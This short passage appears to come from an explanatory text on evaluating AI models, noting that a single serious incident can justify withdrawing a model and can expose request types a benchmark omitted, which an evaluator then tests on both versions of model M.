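A single incident may still be serious enough to justify withdrawing the model, whatever its average failure rate. An incident can also reveal a kind of request that the benchmark left out. The evaluator can then write new prompts of that kind and test both versions of M on them.
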